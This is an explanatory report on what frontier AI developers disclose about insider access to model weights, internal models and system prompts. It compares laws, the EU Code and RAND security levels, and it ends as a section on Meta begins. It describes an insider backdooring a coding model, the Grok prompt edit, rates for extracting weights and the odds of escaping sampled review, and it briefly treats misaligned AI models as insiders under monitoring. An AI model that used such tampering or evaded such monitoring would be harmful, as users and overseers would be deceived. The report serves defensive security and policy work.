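# What Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Chinese AI developers disclose about insider access to their models

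## What insider access means and which developers are compared

Insider access is the access that a developer's staff, contractors, affiliated companies and cloud hosts have to its AI models and the systems behind them. It matters most at companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, because these companies hold files and unreleased systems that outsiders cannot reach. Since 2023 several of them have published access disclosures, which are statements about who can reach what and under which controls.

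The most valuable of these files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer and without paying to train it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are word fragments (a thousand tokens make about 750 English words).

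The hardware need not be specialized either. In October 2026 Meta released a model with 816 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and said two Apple desktop computers could run it, according to AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) adds that the two machines together have up to one terabyte of memory, enough to hold all the weights.

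### Who counts as an insider

Security specialists use *insider* in a narrow and a broad sense, and the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes both. In the narrow sense, an insider is an entity that uses its authorised access in a way the grantor did not approve. In the broad sense, an insider is any person with authorised access to an organisation's resources, honest or not. The broad sense suits AI developers better, provided it includes organisations as well as people. A parent company, a partner with a copy of the model, or a cloud company whose employees run the machines hosting the model (host operators) may have as much access as a staff engineer.

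Insider threats include complacent and unintentional acts as well as malicious ones, according to *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The harm can also be something other than theft. Terry Childs, a network engineer employed by San Francisco, denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo by Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), mentions both Childs and Edward Snowden, who was a National Security Agency contractor, and argues that AI models with authorised access are now insiders too. From here on, "insiders" refers only to people and organisations.

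### Four things an insider can do

Copying the weights is the act that security writers have studied most. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, so whoever first posted the files very likely had permission to have them. A copy gives a small group unusual power because the developer can no longer see what the group asks the model, cut off its access, or stop it from training away the model's refusals. RAND names only two things that a thief still needs, which are computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The structure of the weights may itself reveal the architecture.

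Frontier weights run to terabytes, so an insider's unauthorised copying is easier to notice than the theft of a design idea, which an engineer can memorise. Most work with a model also does not require free read access to the full weight files. A developer can let staff send questions to the model or run approved operations on it through an interface, without giving them access to the files.

Altering the weights is harder to detect. In a hypothetical case, an engineer with permission to write to the weight files gives a coding model a short extra round of training, so that it inserts a subtle security hole whenever a request mentions one particular company's product. Every customer who uses the model afterwards gets the altered version under the developer's name, and nobody can find the change by reading through hundreds of billions of numbers. RAND's study covers only theft, copying and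 mimicry and treats the integrity of the model as a separate matter, so a developer that follows its advice closely could still have weak protection against this kind of tampering.

Insider access also includes internal use, in which the developer's own staff or systems use a model, often before release or with fewer safeguards. Developers commonly keep a helpful-only version of a model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, to measure what the model can do. OpenAI found that versions of its deep research product without safety measures were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An employee who could query such a version might get answers that the public product refuses to give.

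Insider access doesn't require moving any files out of the company, so tools that watch for large transfers would not detect it. A small group could also have a capability months before rivals, customers or regulators knew of it. The group could also give a model work that would otherwise have required many colleagues, any of whom might have objected or told others. This last possibility seems the most important for the concentration of power, and it matters more as models become able to do more unaided.

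An insider can also change a deployed model's behaviour without altering its weights, usually through the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. On 14 May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in answer to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how Grok turned to the subject when a baseball podcast's account asked for a player's statistics. xAI said that an unauthorised modification to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning Pacific time, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for a similar change in February.

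Editing the prompt is powerful because it takes effect quickly and reaches a large audience. A few lines of text put one person's political message into a public service for hours, with no training run or special hardware. xAI could undo the edit by restoring the earlier prompt, whereas a developer can't undo the copying of its weights. But users caught this edit because it was clumsy. A prompt that slightly slanted answers only when one topic came up might have lasted far longer.

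### The controls that companies name

Three technical terms recur in company documents, and each is easier to claim than it sounds. One is least privilege, which means that each person gets only the access their job needs. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies the same limit to software processes that act on a user's behalf. But the company judges what a job needs, so it can follow the principle and still grant very wide access if it believes every researcher should be able to read every set of weights.

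Role-based access control assigns permissions to job roles rather than named individuals. Roles can also inherit permissions from other roles through a hierarchy, as NIST's *role-based access control (RBAC)* entry explains. Assigning permissions by role makes them easier to manage and review, because an employee who changes jobs should lose the old role's access. It does not limit how many people can hold a role, so a company could accurately say it uses role-based access control whether ten or two thousand people can copy its model weights.

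The two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action. NIST's *dual authorization* entry also requires that each of the two be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised step. A colleague who approves a change to a training run without understanding it does not meet that standard. The rule also has to be hard to get around. In the Grok case, an employee circumvented xAI's code-review process, in which engineers ordinarily check a change before it goes live, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

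These controls also differ in how well they address the four acts. Least privilege reduces the number of people who could copy weights. A second approver is most useful against altered weights and altered prompts, where there is a discrete change to inspect. Neither control is enough against the misuse of an internal model, since the user may be authorized to log in and only the content of the requests is wrong. Addressing that misuse requires records of what staff ask the model, and someone outside their team to read them.

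### Control, disclosure and verification

A control is anything that prevents, limits or records an insider's act. An access disclosure is a public statement about a control. Verification is a check by someone outside the company who can test the control and is free to report that it failed. Readers, and sometimes journalists, confuse them. For example, a company writes that it limits access to model weights, and a summary of the document then describes the access as limited.

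The Grok episode shows how much a control and a disclosure can differ. Before May 2025 xAI had a control, code review, which failed. In its disclosure afterwards, xAI said the change had violated its policies and promised stricter review, a 24-hour monitoring team and publication of Grok's system prompts on the software site GitHub. But DeepLearning.AI notes that xAI did not say who was responsible or how the change was made, so the central part of the account rests on the company's word. Grok also generated a description of the offending instruction, which DeepLearning.AI rightly treats as unreliable because language models can generate false information. Outsiders can compare the published prompts with the chatbot's behaviour, but the prompts don't establish that the text on GitHub is always the text in use, or that the new review would stop a determined employee.

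A company that discloses little about insider access may still have strong controls. RAND accepts that AI companies have security information that they "cannot effectively or responsibly communicate externally". The names of the people who can reach the weights, or the exact alarm that a large download would set off, would be useful to an attacker, so a careful company may well publish less than a careless one. RAND still argues that policymakers need some shared understanding of how security measures translate into actual security, because one security team's peculiar view of the risks can affect people far beyond the company. Its scale of security levels, which grades defences by the attacker they could stop, is one attempt to provide that understanding.

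Full disclosure does not prove strong control. METR found in December 2025 that twelve companies, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon but no Chinese developer, had published frontier safety policies, which describe how they evaluate and contain severe risks from their models. Eleven of the twelve policies had provisions on the security of model weights. These figures count documents, so readers cannot tell from them whether Amazon guards its weights better than Alibaba does, and METR does not claim otherwise.

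The category also fits insiders poorly. METR defines it as measures to prevent access to weights "by unauthorized actors", but an insider's access is authorised, at least at first. A company could meet this definition by describing its defences against outside hackers and say little about its own engineers.

Disclosures still have value as evidence, which depends mostly on how specific they are. If a company states that no single employee can copy the weights of its main model, it knows that a former employee or an auditor could show the statement to be false. A statement that the company takes security seriously can't be disproved in this way. The law can further deter false statements. California, for instance, now requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish.

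### The developers

This report compares four American companies and seven Chinese ones. They differ in who owns them, whether they publish their models' weights, and whether they run other companies' models on their own machines.

Where the table names only a model family, the newest version as of December 2026 is unconfirmed. The rows for DeepSeek, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent, and the details of most companies' owners and cloud services, come from older general knowledge and are less certain than the rest.

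| Developer | Latest main model | Weights | Owner | Hosts others' models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Wonder, Wonder Full; Muse Spark Open (all October 2026) | Wonder models closed; Muse Spark Open open | Publicly traded | None known |
| xAI (now SpaceXSI) | Grok family | Closed; some older versions open | SpaceX | Leases computing capacity to Anthropic |
| Microsoft | MAI family | Closed; smaller Phi models open | Publicly traded | Yes (Foundry) |
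| Amazon | Nova family | Closed | Publicly traded | Yes (SageMaker, Bedrock) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V family | Open | Private; grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | None known |
| Alibaba | Qwen family | Mostly open; some top versions closed | Publicly traded | Yes (Alibaba Cloud) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM family | Open | Publicly traded | None known |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Open | Private investors, Alibaba among them | None known |
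| MiniMax | M family | Open | Publicly traded | None known |
| ByteDance | Seed family (sold as Doubao) | Mostly closed | Private | Yes (Volcano Engine) |
| Tencent | Hunyuan family | Mixed | Publicly traded | Yes (Tencent Cloud) |

Meta now has both open and closed models. It built its reputation in AI on the Llama models, whose weights it published, and moved away from that approach with Muse Spark in April 2026. AFP reports that in a single week of October 2026, Meta announced the closed Wonder models and then released Muse Spark Open for anyone to download. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, but a company that publishes one model may still have unreleased ones to protect.

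xAI has changed its name more often than its product. SpaceX bought the company in 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI, and by October the division was calling itself SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Теперь не SpaceXAI, а SpaceX Super Intelligence. Разработчиков Grok переименовали* (2026). The name xAI remains the convenient one, since the company's safety documents from before the purchase carry it.

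The last column of the table matters because a company that hosts another developer's model may have insider access to it. Microsoft and Amazon both offer Meta's open weights through their cloud services, according to Mint, but this exposes no secrets because those weights are public. Hosting a closed model is different because its weights are secret. Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026) mentions that SpaceX leases computing infrastructure to Anthropic, a direct competitor of Grok's developer. Such a lease does not by itself give SpaceX staff a way to read Anthropic's weights. Whether they could depends on who administers the machines, who holds the encryption keys, and whether the weights are ever unencrypted where SpaceX staff can reach them.

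## What laws and voluntary commitments require developers to publish

Before 2025, no American or European law required AI developers to publish anything about insider access. They made their first shared promise at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Signatories agreed to invest in safeguards against insider threats to unreleased weights and to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Zhipu signed in Seoul, and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Tencent did not sign, though some Chinese developers have made commitments in China.

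The Seoul commitments were unenforceable. They also let signatories withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. A company could keep its promise on insider threats while publishing only one sentence about it. But the commitments helped make safety frameworks standard, and California then made them compulsory.

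### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which meet two tests. They have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and they and their affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are far above the revenue threshold, and SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's total because affiliates include a parent company. The computing test is harder for outsiders to check, because only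 the developer knows exactly how much computing it used. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider, when it recommends new definitions, whether anyone other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects. Under the seventh, it must describe how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A framework that describes only defences against outside hackers therefore falls short. The duty also extends to the modification of weights, which RAND's study of weight theft did not cover. But the developer only has to describe its approach. The statute does not require particular controls, limit how many people may have access, or specify how detailed the description must be, so a short paragraph that mentions employees may well be enough.

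SB 53 does not define "unreleased" either. A closed model's weights stay secret even after the public starts using the model through an app, and it seems most natural to treat them as unreleased for as long as they stay secret. A developer could still argue that the duty ends when the model launches.

The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages catastrophic risk from that use. "Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The edit that made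 Grok talk about "white genocide" would not qualify. An executive's use of an unreleased model to gain a political or commercial advantage would not qualify either, unless it led to one of those outcomes.

The most informative material about internal use goes to the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who specifically need them. The public can learn from a developer's published framework that such assessments exist, but has no right to see the assessments or the summaries, which the law exempts from public-records requests.

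Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. Accessing, modifying or copying model weights without authorisation counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer copied a company's best model onto a personal drive and sold it, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless somebody was later hurt or killed. This is probably the statute's largest gap on insider access, because a stolen model may cause harm long after the theft and far from the company.

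The statute gives published statements some legal force. A large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The penalty is at most one million dollars per violation, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents are protected if they report violations to the authorities, and their reports may be a more realistic way for a false claim about access controls to come to light.

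### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but will apply later. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. The amendment adopted California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

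The January 2026 print of the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word, including the protection of unreleased weights from internal parties. Unlike California, it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, so a paragraph that satisfies California might not satisfy New York. Developers also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, though an incident involving weights again counts only if there is death or injury. Privately held developers must tell the state who owns five percent or more of them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can add publication requirements by regulation.

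Companies that only host or use other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's definition also excludes them, because it covers only those who train a model. Microsoft and Amazon may have to publish a framework for their own models, but neither statute requires them to publish which of their cloud staff could access the weights of a customer's model.

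### The EU Code's security measures

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most advanced models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters on every token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer would have security duties under the EU law but not under SB 53.

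Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts prepared and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is much more specific about insiders than either American law.

Each signatory first defines a security goal that states which attackers its defences should stop, and this goal must cover insider threats. The Code's glossary lists senior management, senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models themselves as possible insiders, and it also covers accidental leaks. The mention of senior management is unusual and welcome, because an access policy that an executive can waive offers little protection against that executive. For outside attackers who do not work for a state, the glossary sets a benchmark of about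 ten professionals with several months and up to a million euros. It sets none for insiders, so each signatory decides how capable or well placed an insider its controls should defeat.

An appendix lists the measures. A signatory may replace most of them with alternatives that achieve the same objective, and may phase them in as a model becomes more capable. The measures for weight files include keeping a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypting the files in storage and in transit, and setting alerts for copying to devices the signatory does not manage. Where appropriate, they also include confidential computing, which uses hardware that protects data even while a program is using it. Such hardware could protect a developer's weights from both the developer's own staff and a cloud host's staff.

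The Code separately covers access to the weights through software interfaces. Signatories authorise only the people and software that need this access, require more than a password to log in, and review who has access at least every six months. Their security teams review the interfaces for weaknesses and harden them, for instance by limiting how much data can leave per second. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than eleven days, which gives a security team time to notice.

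Some engineers will still need access without these restrictions. For them, the Code's measure is "limiting the number of people who have non-hardened interface-access to model parameters", though it sets no maximum. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies' own frameworks, describes this as limiting "unmonitored" internal access. The paraphrase is a little misleading, because a company could record everything an engineer does through an interface that isn't hardened. The Code's test is how easily someone could get weights out through the interface.

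Signatories to the Code commit to background checks on employees and contractors who can read or write unreleased weights, who might reasonably gain that access, or who run the systems that grant it. They also commit to inspecting training data for tampering, teaching staff to recognise and report insider threats, and carrying out "periodic personnel integrity testing". The Code does not explain this last phrase, which in other fields usually means staged tests, such as a fake offer of a bribe.

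The list has no two-person rule, so a signatory could follow every measure and still let one authorised engineer change a model alone. It also does not require anyone to review what staff ask a helpful-only model.

### When a weaker model is exempt

None of these security duties apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The duties also end once the developer publishes or securely deletes its own model's weights.

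Suppose the strongest downloadable model scores 60 out of 100 on a broad test of ability and 40 on a test of hacking skill. A company has an unreleased model that scores 50 and 30. Because it is weaker on both tests, the Code's security measures don't apply to it, however secret or commercially valuable its weights are. The measures do apply to the company's newest model, which scores 75 and 55, because no downloadable model matches it. If a rival then releases a downloadable model that scores 80 and 60, the company's newest model becomes exempt too.

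Real comparisons will often be less clear. A model with scores of 50 and 55 would be weaker in general than the original open model but better at hacking, and the Code has no scoring rule for this exemption. Elsewhere, the Code lets signatories treat a new model as no riskier than an older one only if the new model scores no higher on either general tests or tests of the specific risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Signatories are also supposed to interpret the Code's terms in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk. Both points suggest that a model with mixed results should not be exempt, but a company could read the text differently.

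The Code's exemption makes more sense for theft than for tampering. A thief gains little from a model that is worse than a free one, but an insider who altered an exempt model would reach all its users, who may number in the millions. California's SB 53 has no such exemption, so a developer that signed the Code may still have to describe how it protects weights that the Code exempts.

### Who has signed the Code

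As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon and Microsoft as signatories to the whole Code. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, as it said it would in July 2025 (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's*, 2025). That is the chapter relevant to insider access, so xAI has accepted the same security measures as Amazon and Microsoft.

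Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code. Meta was still absent from the September 2026 list of signatories, as were all seven Chinese developers. Absence from the list is weaker evidence of not signing than a refusal is, because the Commission names signatories publicly only if they agree (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

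| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU Code's security chapter, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Signed | Declined |
| xAI | Signed | Signed, without the other two chapters |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed |
| Zhipu | Signed | Not listed |
| MiniMax | Joined later | Not listed |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Tencent | Did not sign | Not listed |

A company that doesn't sign the Code must still obey the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, but it has to show compliance by other means. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Because Meta hasn't signed, outsiders cannot hold its framework to the Code's specific measures, such as the register of copies or the six-monthly review of access.

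### What stays out of public view

Signatories to the Code give the regulator far more information than they give the public. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it sends the Commission's AI Office a report with its security goal, every security measure it has in place, and a justification for each departure from the Code's list. It may black out parts of this report only where national security law requires it. The signatory publishes a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its defences.

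Signatories must also tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, though the Code does not require them to tell the public. The theft of weights counts as such a breach whether or not anyone is hurt, so European officials could learn of an insider theft that California's rules would not require the company to report.

California and New York let developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years. If a security section is short and the document has no redaction notice, the most likely explanation is that the developer wrote little in the first place.

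It is unconfirmed whether any regulator had acted on a developer's security disclosure by December 2026. The Commission gained its power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls only on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and New York's act had not yet taken effect. California's Attorney General could already sue, and a lawsuit would normally be public, but California or Commission officials could also question a company privately. California's first official summary of critical safety incidents, due from January 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated, so it may not identify the companies involved.

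## How to judge what an access disclosure establishes

California's law requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, but the developers decide how much detail to give. The best standard for judging what these descriptions establish is probably still RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, which lists the measures a developer would need at each of five security levels. The study drew on interviews with about thirty experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies.

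### Five security levels

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 also has every measure from SL1 and SL2. The table includes only the measures most relevant to insiders.

| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | What RAND asks about a developer's own people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Give access only to relevant groups of employees; log which account opened the weights and when |
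| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops; record sensitive actions in a log that nobody can edit; track copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Cap the number of people with each kind of access; have several people approve each copy; screen people with access every six months |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed hackers | Hold changes to weight-access code for about a day so that colleagues can object; monitor people with direct access; occasionally test employees' integrity |
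| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Let nobody, even authorised staff, work with the system alone |

For insider access, the biggest difference is between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, a whole development team may have access to the weights. RAND doesn't include insiders among the threats SL2 should stop, though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore truthfully claim SL2 and have little defence against its own engineers.

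At SL3, RAND sets separate caps for three kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly, but only on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. Up to 20 may copy the weights.

Much of the protection comes from the restricted interface, which can limit how much data each person extracts. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could have a quota of one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need 1,000 months, or more than 80 years, to extract a terabyte of weights. Fifty people pooling their quotas would need 20 months, or five if they took a compressed copy a quarter of the size. Compressed copies can still perform well, so RAND advises developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times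 smaller than they are.

These caps are informed guesses. Some of the experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. SL3 would also change how researchers work, because popular software for debugging models and studying their internals requires full access to the weights. RAND describes the levels as benchmarks, not a compliance standard, and in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology.

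### Knowledge that is harder to confine

Besides weights, an insider can take the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to cover these insights. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but an insight such as a new training method also exists in code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. Experts at the workshop behind the study said some of the most valuable insights could leak through an overheard phone call. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, but a stolen training method could improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it.

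Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce role-based access control at level 2 of their scale for insights. Level 3, the first level meant to stop insiders, adds formal compartments and monitoring of employees' behaviour. Level 4 adds a rule that two people or a team must be present for the most sensitive insights. So a company that names only role-based access control has named a measure from below the levels meant to stop insiders. The researchers also warn that an internal coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might reveal restricted information to an employee without permission to see it.

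### Eight questions for any disclosure

The list below is a reading aid that draws on published recommendations. It is not a standard and, unlike some outside ratings, does not produce a grade. If a disclosure leaves a question unanswered, the developer may or may not have the relevant control.

1. Which assets does the statement cover? RAND applies its rules to every copy of the weights, including those that researchers make for experiments, because a thief needs only the least protected one. A statement about "production models" may leave out research copies, and a statement about weights leaves out algorithmic insights.

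2. Which roles have access, or how many people? Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend disclosing the approximate number and seniority of employees who can use internal models. For the weights themselves, the SL3 caps are the obvious comparison. A number means little unless the company also states what those people can do, since running approved operations is much less dangerous than reading the files.

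3. Who approves access? At SL3, RAND wants permissions to expire unless someone renews them, and security staff to review sensitive actions before they go ahead. It matters most whether the approver is independent of the team that wants the access. At SL4, employees should also know whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official.

4. Does copying need a second person? RAND asks for several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each copy of the full weights. A company that mentions "multi-party approval" may mean only changes to code.

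5. What does the company log, and who reads the logs? A log that nobody reads is useful mainly after a theft. RAND therefore adds regular human review of a sample of sensitive actions at SL3, along with automated alerts for unusual behaviour.

6. Does the statement cover internal use of unreleased models? A section on weight security doesn't answer this question. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers disclose which internal uses they prohibit, what safeguards they have and how they have tested them.

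7. Does the wording bind the company? "Will" commits it to something, while "may", "as appropriate" and "for example" leave it free to do less. Charnock and colleagues value disclosures partly as a record against which outsiders can check a company's later conduct, and a permissive sentence gives them nothing to check. Among the policies that METR compared, xAI's lists procedures that it "may utilize", and Amazon's promises that the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards". Amazon's verb is firmer, but "appropriate" still leaves the choice of safeguards to Amazon.

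8. Who outside the company has checked? RAND asks for an outside review at SL2. At SL3 it asks for a highly skilled outside team that receives employee credentials and tries to do what a dishonest insider would. A general security certificate doesn't show that anyone has tried this. Charnock and colleagues describe a closer check, in which David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

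### An invented example

Suppose a company with 3,000 staff publishes one sentence on insider access: "We protect model weights with role-based access controls."

The published sentence is true whether 20 people or 900 can read the weights. In one version of this company, only the 20 people in a role called "weight custodian" can read them, or 0.7 percent of staff. In another, three roles include read access: researcher (640 people), infrastructure engineer (200) and security engineer (60). Together they make up 30 percent of staff.

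The difference could greatly affect the risk of a leak. If, for illustration, each person with access had a one in 10,000 chance per year of leaking the weights or losing control of their account to a thief, and these chances were independent, the first company, with 20 people, would have about a 0.2 percent chance of a leak in a given year. The second, with 900, would have about an 8.6 percent chance. Twenty people would also fit under RAND's cap of 50 for direct access, if they worked on an isolated network, while 900 is 18 times the cap.

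Some statements that sound like more detail would not help, because both companies could truthfully make them. Examples are that they follow least privilege, that only authorised staff have access, or that they review permissions every six months.

A company could distinguish the two by stating, "No more than 25 people, including contractors and administrators who could grant themselves access, can read the weights of any unreleased model." The statement needs to include administrators because a company with 20 custodians might have another 60 people who could add themselves to the role. A looser statement, that fewer than one percent of staff can read the weights, would also work, since that means fewer than 30 people at a company with 3,000 staff. But it would omit any contractors the company doesn't count as staff.

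### Anthropic and OpenAI for comparison

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published more than this, though with gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls, such as multi-party approval and detailed logging, for unreleased weights. It also mentions screening of employees and contractors, rate limits on access through interfaces, and outside audits. But it doesn't say how many people have access or which actions need a second approver, and it says only that the granting of access "may be monitored and logged". It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks from models that circumvent oversight. Both companies have been more specific about how they monitor their internal AI agents. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that an AI monitor covers about 99.9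 percent of its internal coding traffic, with a review delay of 30 minutes. Anthropic describes two layers of monitoring, with explicit sampling rates and a capacity to review roughly thirty summaries a week. These figures are an unusually good answer to the fifth question for AI agents, but they don't establish that the same systems would catch an employee who misuses a model.

### Does detail help attackers?

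Companies can reasonably object that describing their defences in detail would help people who want to defeat them. RAND partly agrees, and advises developers at SL4 to treat important details of their weight security as sensitive and to run some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. Charnock and colleagues also accept that describing specific safeguards, or the results of tests against them, could expose weaknesses.

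But the objection is weak against most of the eight answers. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a policy covers research copies, that it applies to internal use, or that the company wrote "will" rather than "may". Someone who plans to bribe an engineer and then learns that every copy needs two approvals mostly learns that the plan is harder than they thought. On logging, RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, because knowing this deters them. Insiders also work under the routine rules every day, so keeping those rules from the public does little to hide them from insiders.

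Headcounts are a harder case. A published cap does not give a spy the names they need, but a very small number would confirm that each of those people is worth pursuing, and a very large number would show that a recruiter has hundreds of people to choose from. The companies with the best security reason to hide their headcount may therefore be those with the weakest controls. A range such as "fewer than 50" would avoid most of the problem. Charnock and colleagues propose something similar, with a general summary for the public and details such as which employees have access for regulators and trusted third parties. Access is not among the four disclosures they would put first, which cover monitoring, capabilities, safeguards and human review of changes to training.

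Besides names and alarm thresholds, companies should keep private the location of decoy files and any weaknesses they have not yet fixed. It is less clear whether they should also withhold the share of activity that reviewers sample. If reviewers read two percent of sessions at random and have no other way to spot misuse, an employee who misuses a model once has a 98 percent chance of escaping notice. Yet Anthropic has published sampling rates for its agent monitoring, so it apparently considers them safe to disclose.

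Publication could also make companies less willing to examine themselves, since they might have to reveal what they find. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidential outside reviews as a remedy. These could take place in a clean room, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes as an isolated environment where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of a leak. An auditor there could count the accounts with read access to the weights, look for administrators who could grant themselves that access, and publish only whether the total is below the company's stated cap.

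## Meta's framework and the Muse Spark security paragraph

For years Meta had little reason to answer the eight questions, because it gave away the weights of its main Llama models. In February 2023 it shared the first, LLaMA, only with approved researchers, but about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. That July Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for general download.

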